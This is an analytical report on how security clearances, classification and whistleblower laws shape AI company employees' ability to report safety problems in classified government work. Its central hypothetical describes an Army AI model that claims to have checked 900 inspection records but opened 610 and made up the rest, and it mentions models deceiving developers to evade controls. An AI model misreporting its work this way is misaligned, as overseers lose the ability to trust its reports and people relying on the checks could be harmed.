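| The public version of a model invents drug doses | Normally not classified | The company found it in its own product |
| An analyst on a secret network finds a fault that the public version shares | Unclear | The fault may be releasable, but not how she found it |

The last case resembles that of the executive who, while on Army duty, saw his company's model invent fuel figures. An official can release information about the fault without revealing the operation, but the analyst can't make that decision herself.

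A leak does not automatically declassify anything, so a cleared employee can't confirm or correct classified information that is already in the news. This difficulty arose after a test of Anthropic's Mythos model on sensitive government systems. At a hearing on June 11, 2026, Senator Mark Warner said, citing the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) later reported a milder account from an unnamed official, who said that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

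Finding a way into a system is very different from breaking into it. The NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment. The Constitution protects a senator from prosecution for what he says at a hearing, but an engineer who worked on the test would have had no such protection if she had told a reporter that the senator was exaggerating.

### Nuclear tests with secret results

The safety evidence from Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons, is partly public and partly secret. In April 2024, NNSA specialists began testing whether Claude 3 Sonnet would give users dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first time a frontier model had been used in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The company did not disclose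 the findings.

Ordinary company testers would struggle to do this work because they lack the secret knowledge needed to tell whether a chatbot's description of a bomb component is correct. An official who confirmed that it was correct would be giving away a secret. Anthropic wrote in its safety report on Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, that it runs no nuclear evaluations of its own, receives only "high-level metrics and guidance" from the agency, and does not publish the results.

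The law on nuclear secrets is also unusually strict. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, and the government maintains that this applies even if a private person works it out from public sources. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb whose author said he had used no secret documents. The government dropped the case after others published similar material. No court has settled how the rule applies when an AI model derives a working design.

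The two sides built something useful despite the secrecy. After a year of testing, the agency wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that Anthropic's team was allowed to see. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts nuclear conversations into harmful and harmless ones. The team tested it on hundreds of invented prompts because the agency couldn't share its secrets and the company wouldn't share its users' conversations. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was 96.2%, which implies that only about a quarter of the prompts were harmless, so the test was a weak check for false alarms. In real use, the classifier did raise false alarms, including over conversations about news from the Middle East.

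Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the promise that Claude won't help build a bomb "security theater". She argued that the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. The published figures don't resolve this, because they measure how well the classifier recognises dangerous questions, not whether Claude could answer them. The agency's test results might show whether it could, at least for the models it tested, but they are secret.

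Anthropic also lacks information. In the same report on Opus 4.5, it wrote that it had trouble judging whether the model could help a government's biological weapons programme, partly because of "information access restrictions". Its staff were deciding whether the model was safe to release without knowing everything the government knew about the threat. This is a good argument for clearing more safety researchers, though they couldn't publish the answer if they learned it.

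The arrangement also depends on politics. In March 2026, after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported that the order could affect this work.

### Secrets that companies keep by choice

A company can also keep an unclassified discovery secret. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had first reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

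The statement does not mention classification. The companies made the discoveries while testing their unreleased models, and such work is normally outside the classification rules. The NSA's analysis could well be classified, especially if it lists which military systems use the weak algorithms. But as far as outsiders know, the companies are withholding their own work voluntarily.

The government has had a good deal of influence over these choices. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the matter stayed secret for months after the companies told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then paused their AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, sources told Reuters in a story The Jerusalem Post ran as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. *The world is not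 ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the White House promoted the joint statement alongside one from the Director of National Intelligence. A company that wants government contracts may find such a request hard to refuse, even though it is not a secrecy order.

The difference matters a lot to an employee who thinks the companies waited too long to warn the public. If she had told a reporter about the findings in October without holding a clearance, she would probably have broken her employment contract, and the company could have fired and sued her. A prosecutor might have tried to charge her under section 793, which doesn't use the word "classified", but courts have generally applied it to information the government keeps closely held. If the findings had been classified and she had signed Standard Form 312, she would have risked years in prison for the same conversation.

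The NSA is now considering rules that would bring more of this research under government secrecy. According to Reuters, it may require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that experts doubted the plan could work, partly because foreign researchers might have to stop work they had started themselves. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, said nobody can keep "a monopoly over math".

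The rules could also limit debate inside the companies. A researcher can now debate when to issue a warning with any colleague the company has allowed to see the findings. If the government classified the findings, the company would no longer decide whom she could discuss them with.

### Reporting on herself and her colleagues

Under a 2017 directive from the Director of National Intelligence, a cleared employee must also tell the government about her foreign travel, close relationships with foreigners, arrests and serious money troubles. If a journalist asks her for classified information, she must report that too, even if she refuses to give it. These duties can be a nuisance for an AI researcher, because many of her closest colleagues may come from abroad.

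The same directive requires her to report certain things about other cleared people, including drug use, unexplained wealth, a refusal to follow security rules, and any activity that raises doubts about whether they should keep a clearance. So if a researcher tells a cleared friend at work that she is thinking of calling a newspaper about a secret project, the friend may have to report her.

Her company must run an insider-threat programme, which gathers information from managers, personnel files and computer logs to spot employees who might leak secrets or do damage. It must also report to the government any "adverse information" about cleared staff. The regulation defines this as information that reflects badly on a person's integrity or character and suggests that she may not protect secrets, that her access may not be in the interest of national security, or that she is an insider threat.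 The company may not report rumour or innuendo.

The government also looks for problems itself through continuous vetting, in which automated systems check criminal, financial and other records for as long as a person holds a clearance, instead of only every five or ten years. If the checks find a possible problem, an adjudicator weighs it under the same thirteen guidelines as for a new clearance, and must resolve any doubt in favour of national security, which in practice means against the employee.

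### Could a safety objection count against her?

On a plain reading of the rules, a safety objection is not adverse information. An employee who writes a memo arguing that a model isn't reliable enough to choose targets gives no reason to doubt her honesty or her ability to keep a secret. None of the thirteen guidelines makes criticism of a weapon or a policy a reason to remove a clearance, and the executive order behind insider-threat programmes forbids using them to detect or deter lawful whistleblowing.

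However, what she does to support her objection could count against her. If she copies error logs to her own laptop to prove her point, she has broken the rules on handling secrets. If she searches files that her job doesn't require, her access records may look the same as a spy's. Volunteering at an AI safety think tank could also cause trouble, because one guideline covers even unpaid service with any organisation that analyses or publishes on defence, intelligence or protected technology, which could easily include the think tank. The guideline is aimed at conflicts with her security duties, and she can often resolve the problem by reporting the work in advance.

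The harder cases depend on how other people describe the employee. Suppose she refuses to install an update on a classified system because she believes the update is unsafe. Her manager could tell the security officer that she has a technical disagreement, or that she is angry, uncooperative and has access to secrets. Both descriptions might be sincere. Security training often lists disgruntlement as a warning sign, and people who have lost an argument about safety are often disgruntled. A cautious security officer may prefer to report her, since the company could be in trouble if it said nothing and she later leaked secrets.

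There is no well-known case of an AI company's employee losing a clearance over a safety objection. That is only weak evidence that this doesn't happen, because the government doesn't announce suspensions and employees have good reasons to keep them quiet. The risk is probably small for someone who writes a careful memo and follows the security rules. But she can't know in advance how her manager will describe the memo, and she can't do her job if she loses her clearance.

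### Why courts rarely review the decision

If the government wants to revoke her clearance, she normally receives written reasons and can reply. Employees of defence contractors can also ask for a hearing before an administrative judge at the Pentagon, and can appeal to a board there. The government can suspend her access in the meantime, and even if she wins, the update she objected to may already have been running for a year.

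The Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* will make it much harder for her to go to an ordinary court. Thomas Egan was a labourer at a submarine base in Washington State. The Navy denied him a clearance, largely because of his criminal record, and then fired him because the job required one. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints. The Supreme Court had to decide whether the board could rule that the Navy had been wrong about the clearance.

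The Court held, by five votes to three, that the board could check whether the job required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether Egan was trustworthy. The majority reasoned that the president controls access to secrets as commander in chief, and that nobody has a right to a clearance. It also saw a clearance decision as a prediction about how a person will behave, which outsiders lack the expertise to second-guess. Congress can provide for more review, but it has to do so specifically. The dissenters warned that an agency could use a clearance decision to get around the protections Congress had given employees.

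Judges have since applied *Egan* well beyond that board. If a researcher lost her clearance and sued her company for firing her, the court would probably not review whether she deserved to lose it, and without that review she may have no case. The Supreme Court has left more room for claims that an agency violated the Constitution, though these are difficult to prove.

In 2012 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. allowed one other kind of claim. It held that Wilfred Rattigan, an FBI official, could sue over a security investigation if he showed that colleagues had started it with information they knew was false. He later lost for lack of evidence, and another appeals court has refused to examine even the start of an investigation. The 2012 ruling might help a researcher whose manager invented a security violation, but not one whose manager honestly thought her objections made her a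 risk.

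## Lawful ways to report a danger seen in classified work

Several federal laws protect a cleared employee who reports a danger, provided they cover both the subject of her report and the person she tells. Which law applies depends mostly on the agency her company was working for when she found the problem.

Suppose a safety researcher at an AI company is helping the Army run a model on a Secret network. The model checks inspection records for helicopter parts and flags any part that looks worn. One day its output lists all 900 records from a depot as checked, but the logs show that it opened only 610 and made up the results for the rest. She finds the same pattern on four other days. The fault hasn't hurt anybody so far, and the Army likes the model because it is fast.

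### Work for the armed forces

Section 4701 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code protects employees of Defense Department contractors and subcontractors. Their employers may not fire, demote or otherwise punish them for reporting what they reasonably believe is evidence of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The section also covers reports of gross mismanagement of a contract, gross waste of the department's money, abuse of authority and breaches of the law connected with the contract. Employees who turn out to be wrong are still protected if their belief was reasonable.

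She can report to a manager or colleague whose job includes investigating or dealing with misconduct, or to the department official who oversees the contract. She can also report to an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office, any member of Congress, a representative of a congressional committee, law enforcement or a court. But the section does not authorise her to disclose classified information to any of them.

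The official who oversees the contract is often the most practical person outside the company to tell, because he can restrict the model's use during an investigation. But he may have recommended the model himself, and then he would not welcome a report that a third of its results are made up.

If the company fires her for reporting the fault, she has three years to complain to the Pentagon's inspector general. The inspector general normally has 180 days to investigate, and the department then has 30 days to decide whether to order the company to take her back and pay her lost wages. If the department refuses, or doesn't issue an order within 210 days of her complaint, she can sue the company and ask for a jury. She may therefore spend seven months without a salary before she can go to court. No employment contract can take these rights away.

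The section protects her less when the pressure comes from the government. A company may not punish her merely because an official asks it to, but it may if the official has the authority to order the punishment and the order leaves the company no choice. For example, an official who controls access to the site might order the company to take her off the project.

Congress may be about to change this. The stated purpose of the House's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (2026) is to protect whistleblowers "when a Federal employee orders a reprisal". The Senate passed its version without objection in May (Congressional Record, 2026). House leaders scheduled an amended version for November 30 (Newsroom America, *House Returns Week of November 30 With Whistleblower, Transplant and Affordability Bills*, 2026), but the House postponed it after a quorum objection (Bureaucracy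 Times, *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill*, 2026). If the House passes the amended version, the Senate will have to approve that version too before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

### Work for an intelligence agency

Section 4701 does not cover what a contractor's employee discovers while working for an intelligence agency. If the researcher had found the same fault in a model that summarises intercepted messages for the NSA, she would have to rely on section 3234 of Title 50, *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community*.

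| | Defence contracts (section 4701) | Intelligence contracts (section 3234) |
|---|---|---|
| Mismanagement | Only if gross | Any |
| Recipients inside the company | People responsible for investigating or dealing with misconduct | Her direct supervisors, other supervisors responsible for the subject, and the head of the company |
| Recipients in Congress | Any member, or a committee's representative | The two intelligence committees and their members |
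| Remedy | Inspector general's investigation, then a possible jury trial | Whatever procedure the president provides, with no stated right to sue |

An intelligence contractor's employee can therefore report more kinds of problem but has a weaker remedy if her employer punishes her. Section 3234 also expressly covers reports she makes in the normal course of her duties. This helps a safety researcher, whose company could otherwise argue that she wasn't protected because reporting faults was part of her job.

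A contractor's engineer who supports a model in an Army intelligence unit may be protected by neither law. Section 4701 excludes work for every part of the intelligence community, including the Army's intelligence units. Section 3234 covers contractors for six named agencies, such as the CIA and the NSA, and for any other unit that the president has designated as mainly an intelligence body, so it could apply to her only if the president has designated her unit. She should ask a lawyer which law, if any, covers her contract before she reports anything, and the lawyer may need a clearance to answer.

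### Getting a complaint to the intelligence committees

An intelligence contractor's employee can also ask an inspector general to pass her complaint to Congress. Under the U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, the complaint must be about an "urgent concern". This includes a serious or flagrant problem or deficiency in an intelligence activity that is a matter of national security and "not a difference of opinion concerning public policy matters". A model that invents parts of its intelligence summaries could well qualify, even if no law is broken.

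She can write to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community. If she works on a contract for the NSA or one of three other Pentagon intelligence agencies, she can also write to the Defense Department's inspector general. Once she confirms that she intends to report to Congress, the inspector general has 14 days to decide whether her complaint appears credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the Director of National Intelligence or the head of the agency, who has seven days to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees.

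If the inspector general doesn't find the complaint credible, she can approach the committees herself. She must first notify the director or agency head through the inspector general, then get and follow instructions on how to contact the committees securely. She can't ask a court to review any of these decisions. But she may tell a member or staffer of either committee that she has filed a complaint and when, which gives the committee a reason to ask what happened to it.

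The procedure failed in 2019, when the acting director withheld a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general had found the complaint credible and urgent, but Justice Department lawyers had disagreed. Congress has since given inspectors general the sole authority within the executive branch to decide what counts as urgent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower* (2022).

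Even after that change, a researcher can't count on a complaint reaching Congress within three weeks. A complaint filed in May 2025 about Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, did not reach senior members of Congress until February 2026, partly because of a dispute over instructions for handling it securely. The inspector general's office had judged the allegation against Gabbard not credible, and she denied wrongdoing.

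### When she loses her clearance instead of her job

An official who wants to punish the researcher can act against her security clearance without getting her fired. Section 3341 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code forbids agency officials to do this in retaliation for a lawful report to an inspector general, a supervisor in her chain of command or a responsible official at the contracting agency. It covers contractors' employees as well as government employees.

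The ban in section 3341 applies only to agency officials, so it doesn't cover the company's security officer if he tells the government that the researcher has become hostile and unreliable. The researcher could argue that his report was itself a reprisal under section 4701 or 3234, but she would have to show that he made it because of her complaint. He also has a legal duty to report some concerns about cleared staff.

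The agency can suspend her clearance for up to a year, and sometimes longer, while it investigates. She can't appeal the suspension under this section, but if it revokes her clearance, she has 90 days to appeal within the agency. An inspector general must look into the facts, according to *Making Lawful Disclosures*, a page from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. If she wins, the agency must try to restore her to her previous position and may pay her up to $300,000 in damages.

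This case will be harder for her to win than one about losing her job. Under section 4701, once she shows that her report contributed to the firing, the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. Under section 3341, the agency only has to show that it would probably have made the same decision, and the reviewer must give "utmost deference" to the agency's view of the security threat. Her last appeal is to the Director of National Intelligence.

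Losing the clearance could also defeat a lawsuit over her job. One federal appeals panel applied *Egan* and held that it could not hear a former contractor employee's retaliation claim, according to Jenner & Block's *Fifth Circuit Panel Holds It Lacks Subject Matter Jurisdiction*.

### A danger that breaks no rule

The helicopter fault fits section 4701 fairly well. Courts have considered what makes a danger "substantial and specific" in cases about federal employees. In one, Teresa Chambers, a chief of the US Park Police, had warned that she had too few officers, and a federal appeals court looked at how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. The researcher can point to 290 unchecked records, any of which might belong to a cracked rotor part on a helicopter that flies next week.

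Her case would be weaker if the model summarised minutes of supply meetings and left some out. That might waste money, but it would be hard to name anyone it would injure. She could claim gross mismanagement if officials knew about the fault and kept relying on the summaries, but a single overlooked bug would probably not be enough.

Now suppose the Army plans to let the model order parts and schedule repairs without human approval. The researcher fears that a model which conceals skipped work will eventually conceal something worse. Her fear is reasonable, and AI companies employ safety researchers partly to anticipate such problems. But the plan is legal, and she can't say what will go wrong or when. Neither section clearly protects her if she takes this objection to an inspector general or a senator.

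The intelligence rules similarly do not protect a disagreement over policy, strategy, analysis or priorities unless she has a reasonable concern that something is illegal or unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections In Brief*. The urgent concern procedure is broader because it covers a flagrant "deficiency," which can be legal. But it excludes disputes about public policy, and an agency could describe the decision to give a model more freedom as a matter of public policy.

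AI employees have complained about this gap in unclassified work too. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. Federal contractors' employees are somewhat better off because the laws protecting them cover reports of dangers as well as crimes, but the danger has to be specific.

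One argument for the limit is that without it, anybody who lost an argument about which model to buy could take it to Congress and claim legal protection, and the military would struggle to make decisions. But the test works better for a cracked part than for an AI model, whose worst failures may come up in situations that nobody has thought to try. The researcher has a stronger case if she can show a specific danger, for example by running the model on a hundred simulated repair schedules and finding that it hides a missed repair in six of them. Her case is also stronger if the company knows about the fault and conceals it from the Army, because that may break the contract or the law.

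### What has changed for inspectors general

Most of these protections depend on an inspector general who is independent and has time to investigate. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, and more than a dozen others without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. That September a federal judge found the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate them. A new inspector general can still do the job well, but knows that even an unlawful dismissal may not be reversed.

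Hegseth's seven-day limit for judging complaints, in force since September 2025, is half the time the urgent concern law allows. Newhouse (2026) reported in *Anti-fraud overhaul clears House despite Democratic concerns over privacy and IG independence* that many Democrats opposed an anti-fraud bill the House passed in June 2026, partly because they feared it would give the administration more political influence over inspectors general.

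A December 2024 law helps whistleblowers by letting them give classified information to an intelligence inspector general even if they have no clearance or authority to have it. If they follow the security procedures, the law treats the disclosure as authorised and protects them from prosecution for it. The U.S. Code still requires them to store and handle the information properly, so they can't take the logs home first.

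The administration has considered a large expansion of nondisclosure agreements at federal agencies (Wagner, 2026, *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs*). This could make a complaint harder to prove or pursue, because the Army mechanics who could confirm the researcher's account might be more nervous about doing so.

An executive order of November 20, 2026 is more directly relevant to AI companies. It requires government contractors to tell the White House when Congress asks them for information and to follow its instructions on what to withhold. *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says* (Will, 2026) reports that, under the order, agencies should consider ending the contracts of companies that don't comply or barring them from new ones. An executive order can't repeal section 4701, so the researcher keeps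 her protection if she contacts a senator. But if the senator then asks her company for the test results, the White House will learn of the request and can tell the company to withhold them.

### The new AI laws

California, New York and Congress have considered special rules for people who work on advanced AI, but none would help the researcher much with the helicopter records.

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, protects employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. A safety researcher should qualify, but an engineer who installs the model for the Army may not. Covered employees can report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger resulting from a "catastrophic risk". They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor or certain colleagues who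 can investigate.

That risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also come from one of a short list of causes, such as a model evading the control of its developer or user. A helicopter crash would rarely meet the threshold. The definition also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. The Army's use of the model is lawful, so the danger the researcher saw would probably fall outside the definition even if thousands of lives were at stake. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

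SB 53 is more useful if the public version of the model has the same fault. The act requires the company to report serious incidents to the state, including cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If the researcher finds such an incident in ordinary company tests and the company doesn't report it, she can report the violation without disclosing any classified information. The largest developers must also give her an anonymous way to raise the problem internally.

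New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but has no whistleblower section. Employees in New York would rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which covers illegal acts and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. Developers can leave information out of their published plans if federal law requires confidentiality, and neither state can authorise anybody to reveal a federal secret.

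The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley and senators from both parties introduced it in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI, including a danger to national security. They could report inside the company, to regulators or to any member of Congress. An employee punished for reporting could complain to the Labor Department and later sue.

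For the helicopter records, this bill would mostly duplicate section 4701. It could help intelligence contractors' employees more, because it would give them a right to sue, which section 3234 does not. But it protects only lawful acts, so it would not let them give classified details to people who aren't authorized to receive them. The danger would also still have to be substantial and specific, so the bill would not cover the researcher's more general fear about giving the model more control.

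Congress does not appear to have passed the bill as of early December 2026, and the bill will lapse if it isn't passed before January 3. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to expand the current proposals. They cite a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and a better law might not make such a case easier to prove.

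### Whom the researcher can tell

The researcher first wants to talk to an uncleared colleague who designed the model's system for reporting its own work. He is probably the best person to explain the fault, but she is not allowed to give him the classified details, and no whistleblower law protects her if she does. She can ask the Army to approve an unclassified description for him. It might approve "the model sometimes reports checks that it did not perform", which reveals nothing about helicopters and may be all he needs.

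Next she considers the company's board. Some directors may not be allowed to see the logs, and the law may not protect her if she reports to them. Section 4701 covers reports to managers and employees who deal with misconduct, and an outside director may be neither. Section 3234 lists supervisors and the head of the company but not the board. She is safer if she first tells a cleared manager responsible for safety, or the company's senior manager, and asks that person to inform the board.

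The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, may have the best technical staff for the problem, but neither section lists it as a recipient. She would need the Army's permission to share classified results with it. Without that permission, she could lose her clearance even if everyone she told held a clearance too. SB 53 protects reports to a federal authority, which probably includes the center, but only if the problem falls within that act. The official who oversees the contract could instead ask the center to test the model, which would give its staff a reason to see the evidence.

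The Pentagon's inspector general is probably her best choice if the company and the contract official do nothing. Section 4701 protects the report, and the office has staff who can receive classified complaints. She should say where the logs are instead of copying them, and explain which five days to look at and how to compare the model's reports with the files it opened. An investigator with no AI training can follow that comparison within a week, whereas a long memo on deceptive models might seem too speculative to pursue.

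She could also call a senator's office. Because this is an Army contract, section 4701 protects a report to any senator, but the person who answers the phone is unlikely to have a clearance. If the contract's existence is not classified, she can safely say that she has reported a safety problem on a defence contract to the inspector general. The office can then arrange a secure meeting with someone authorised to hear the rest. If she had found the fault at the NSA, she would need to approach a member of an intelligence committee, and would be wise to file with the inspector general first.

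If the researcher gives classified details to a reporter, none of these laws protects her, and she could go to prison. She has little protection even if she leaves those details out, because Section 4701 does not include reporters among the people a contractor's employee may tell. The company could fire her for giving an interview about the public version of the model. A civil servant can sometimes claim whistleblower protection for telling the press about an unclassified danger. Chambers did so after she spoke to *The Washington Post*, and she eventually got her job back.

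## Does a clearance silence objections? The argument and the historical evidence

Whistleblower laws suit an employee who reports a specific danger to a particular official. Technology workers more often object by signing letters, refusing tasks or quitting. Those laws cover few such protests, and secrecy could prevent many of them.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case that clearances weaken safety dissent has four premises:

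1. Employees' objections have changed what their companies do.
2. To object effectively, employees need to know how customers use their work, discuss it with colleagues, and appeal to people outside if their managers ignore them.
3. Classification restricts all three.
4. The government can withdraw a clearance, so a cleared employee risks more by objecting than an uncleared one.

If all four hold, moving AI work into classified settings weakens employees as a check on unsafe systems.

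The secrecy rules for classified work clearly limit what employees may learn and whom they may tell. The government can also withdraw a clearance, although nobody knows how often it does so to punish an objection. The claims about how protest works are more open to doubt, partly because people can sometimes object without knowing how a customer uses their work. For example, an engineer can oppose autonomous weapons without knowing whether her own model steers one.

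The conclusion is also comparative, holding that employees are a weaker check than they would be if the same work were unclassified. Companies punish protest over unclassified work too. Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* reports that Google fired more than two dozen employees in 2024 after protests against Project Nimbus, a contract with Israel. So knowing that a cleared dissenter lost his job or got his way isn't enough to prove or refute the argument.

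### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of a dissenter's options in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Someone who thinks an organisation is going wrong can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty is the attachment that stops people leaving at the first disappointment and gives voice time to work. Managers listen more carefully to an engineer who might quit, but if the people who care most about safety quit first, fewer remain to complain.

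Suppose an engineer supports a model on a Secret network and comes to think it ranks targets badly. She can complain to her cleared manager, but she can't post her evidence on the company message board, where 300 colleagues might back her. She can resign, but she can't explain why in any detail, so her exit puts less pressure on the company than a public resignation would. It may also do more harm to her career, because her clearance makes her attractive to other defence contractors and she could lose that advantage if she leaves classified work altogether.

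If a safety researcher at an AI company is proud that the government trusts her, loyalty may lead her to stay and argue, or it may make her feel that arguing is a betrayal. Hirschman saw a related problem among American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. Their colleagues came to treat a regular doubter as the official dissenter. He could ease his conscience by stating his objections at every meeting, but everyone else could predict and discount them. Hirschman also noticed that the more harm an organisation could do, the easier its members found it to justify staying, because they could hope to prevent the worst. The safety researcher could easily, and perhaps rightly, reason the same way.

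### Have employees changed what companies do?

The best evidence that clearances have silenced objections comes from Google in 2018. In September 2017, the company had signed a contract to help the Pentagon's Project Maven analyse drone footage with AI. Most staff outside the cloud division only learned of it five months later, when questions spread on internal message boards, according to Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018). The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had tried to conceal the deal by working through another contractor.

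More than 4,000 employees then signed a letter saying "Google should not be in the business of war" and asking the company to cancel the project and to publish and enforce a policy against such work, according to the text in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018). At least a dozen people resigned. On June 1, Diane Greene, who ran the cloud division, told her staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). A week later, Google published principles that ruled out work on weapons.

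A much smaller protest earlier that year may have mattered as much. Nine engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an "air gap", a feature that isolates a customer's data on separate machines. Google needed it to compete for sensitive military contracts. One person told Bloomberg that Google's top technical executive postponed the feature, while another said the engineers only got its scope reduced. The air gap was not especially hard to build, and Google could have given the job to somebody else. But the nine engineers were influential, and they knew what the feature was for without seeing anything secret.

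So employees can change what a company does, perhaps even without a majority, since the signers made up only about 5% of Google's full-time staff. But the victory was limited. The military found other suppliers, with Palantir taking over the work, and Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles on February 4, 2025, according to TechRadar's *‘Human lives are already being lost’*. The protest had a more lasting effect on the Pentagon. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that some officials were still reluctant to rely on Google in March 2026 because of what had happened in 2018.

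Maven also fits the claim about what protesters need. Employees found out about the contract, argued about it on message boards and got help from reporters. Greene had told them it was worth $9 million, but reporters revealed that Google expected it to grow to as much as $250 million a year, and she later admitted her figure was wrong. This was possible partly because the work was not secret. According to Fortune (2018), Google said the contract covered only non-classified images. If the project itself had been classified, an employee who explained it on a message board could have gone to prison.

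The letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (June 2024) is weaker evidence. Eleven of its 13 signers had worked or still worked at OpenAI, and the other two at Google DeepMind. Six stayed anonymous, including all four who were still at OpenAI. The signers asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, and support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish anyone who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

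OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms for most former employees on May 23, twelve days before the letter, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). One of the signers, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused those terms when he left, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in shares, as Sayidali and colleagues recount. The company dropped the terms after the news site Vox reported on them. His exit and the press coverage therefore did more to end the terms than the letter did. The letter may also have contributed to the whistleblower protections in California's SB 53, but it would be hard to show how much.

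The letter would also have done little for cleared staff even if every company had accepted it in full, because OpenAI can promise not to punish someone for revealing its own secrets but not the government's.

### The 2026 letter against classified work

Google employees sent Sundar Pichai their letter against classified military work on April 27, 2026. The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026) counted more than 560 signatures, and AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) put the number above 600 the same day. A week later there were around a thousand, according to a DeepMind researcher in Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026). About two-fifths of the early signers worked on AI, and a similar share in the cloud division. More than 20 were directors or vice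 presidents. About a third withheld their names because they feared retaliation, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

The signers made much the same argument. Classified networks have no connection to Google's own systems, so the company can't see what the military asks its models or what it does with the answers. Harmful uses, they wrote, "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". So they wanted Google to refuse all classified work instead of promising to keep out of weapons and mass surveillance.

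Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Employees learned about it from news stories shared in group chats. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, interpreted the contract as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful. If he is right, Google might have to remove refusals that an engineer has trained into the model.

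Classification doesn't explain this defeat. The signers organised in the open, used public facts and talked to the press. Google had other ways to keep them weak. After Maven it shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, a former employee who resigned over that project told Nolan, and some staff never heard about the 2026 letter. A thousand signatures represented roughly half a percent of the about 190,000 employees at Alphabet, Google's parent company, a tenth of the share that had opposed Maven. Far more money was also involved. Several rivals had already agreed to similar terms, and Google described itself as part of "a broad consortium" serving the military, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Brushes Off Staff Revolt Over 'Proudly' Signing Trump Pentagon AI Deal*. The one company that had refused, Anthropic, was fighting the government in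 court over the consequences.

So ordinary corporate secrecy and a changed market can defeat a protest even without classification. The letter shows that many employees expected secrecy to weaken their position in future, but they wrote it before the classified work began, so it can't show whether they were right.

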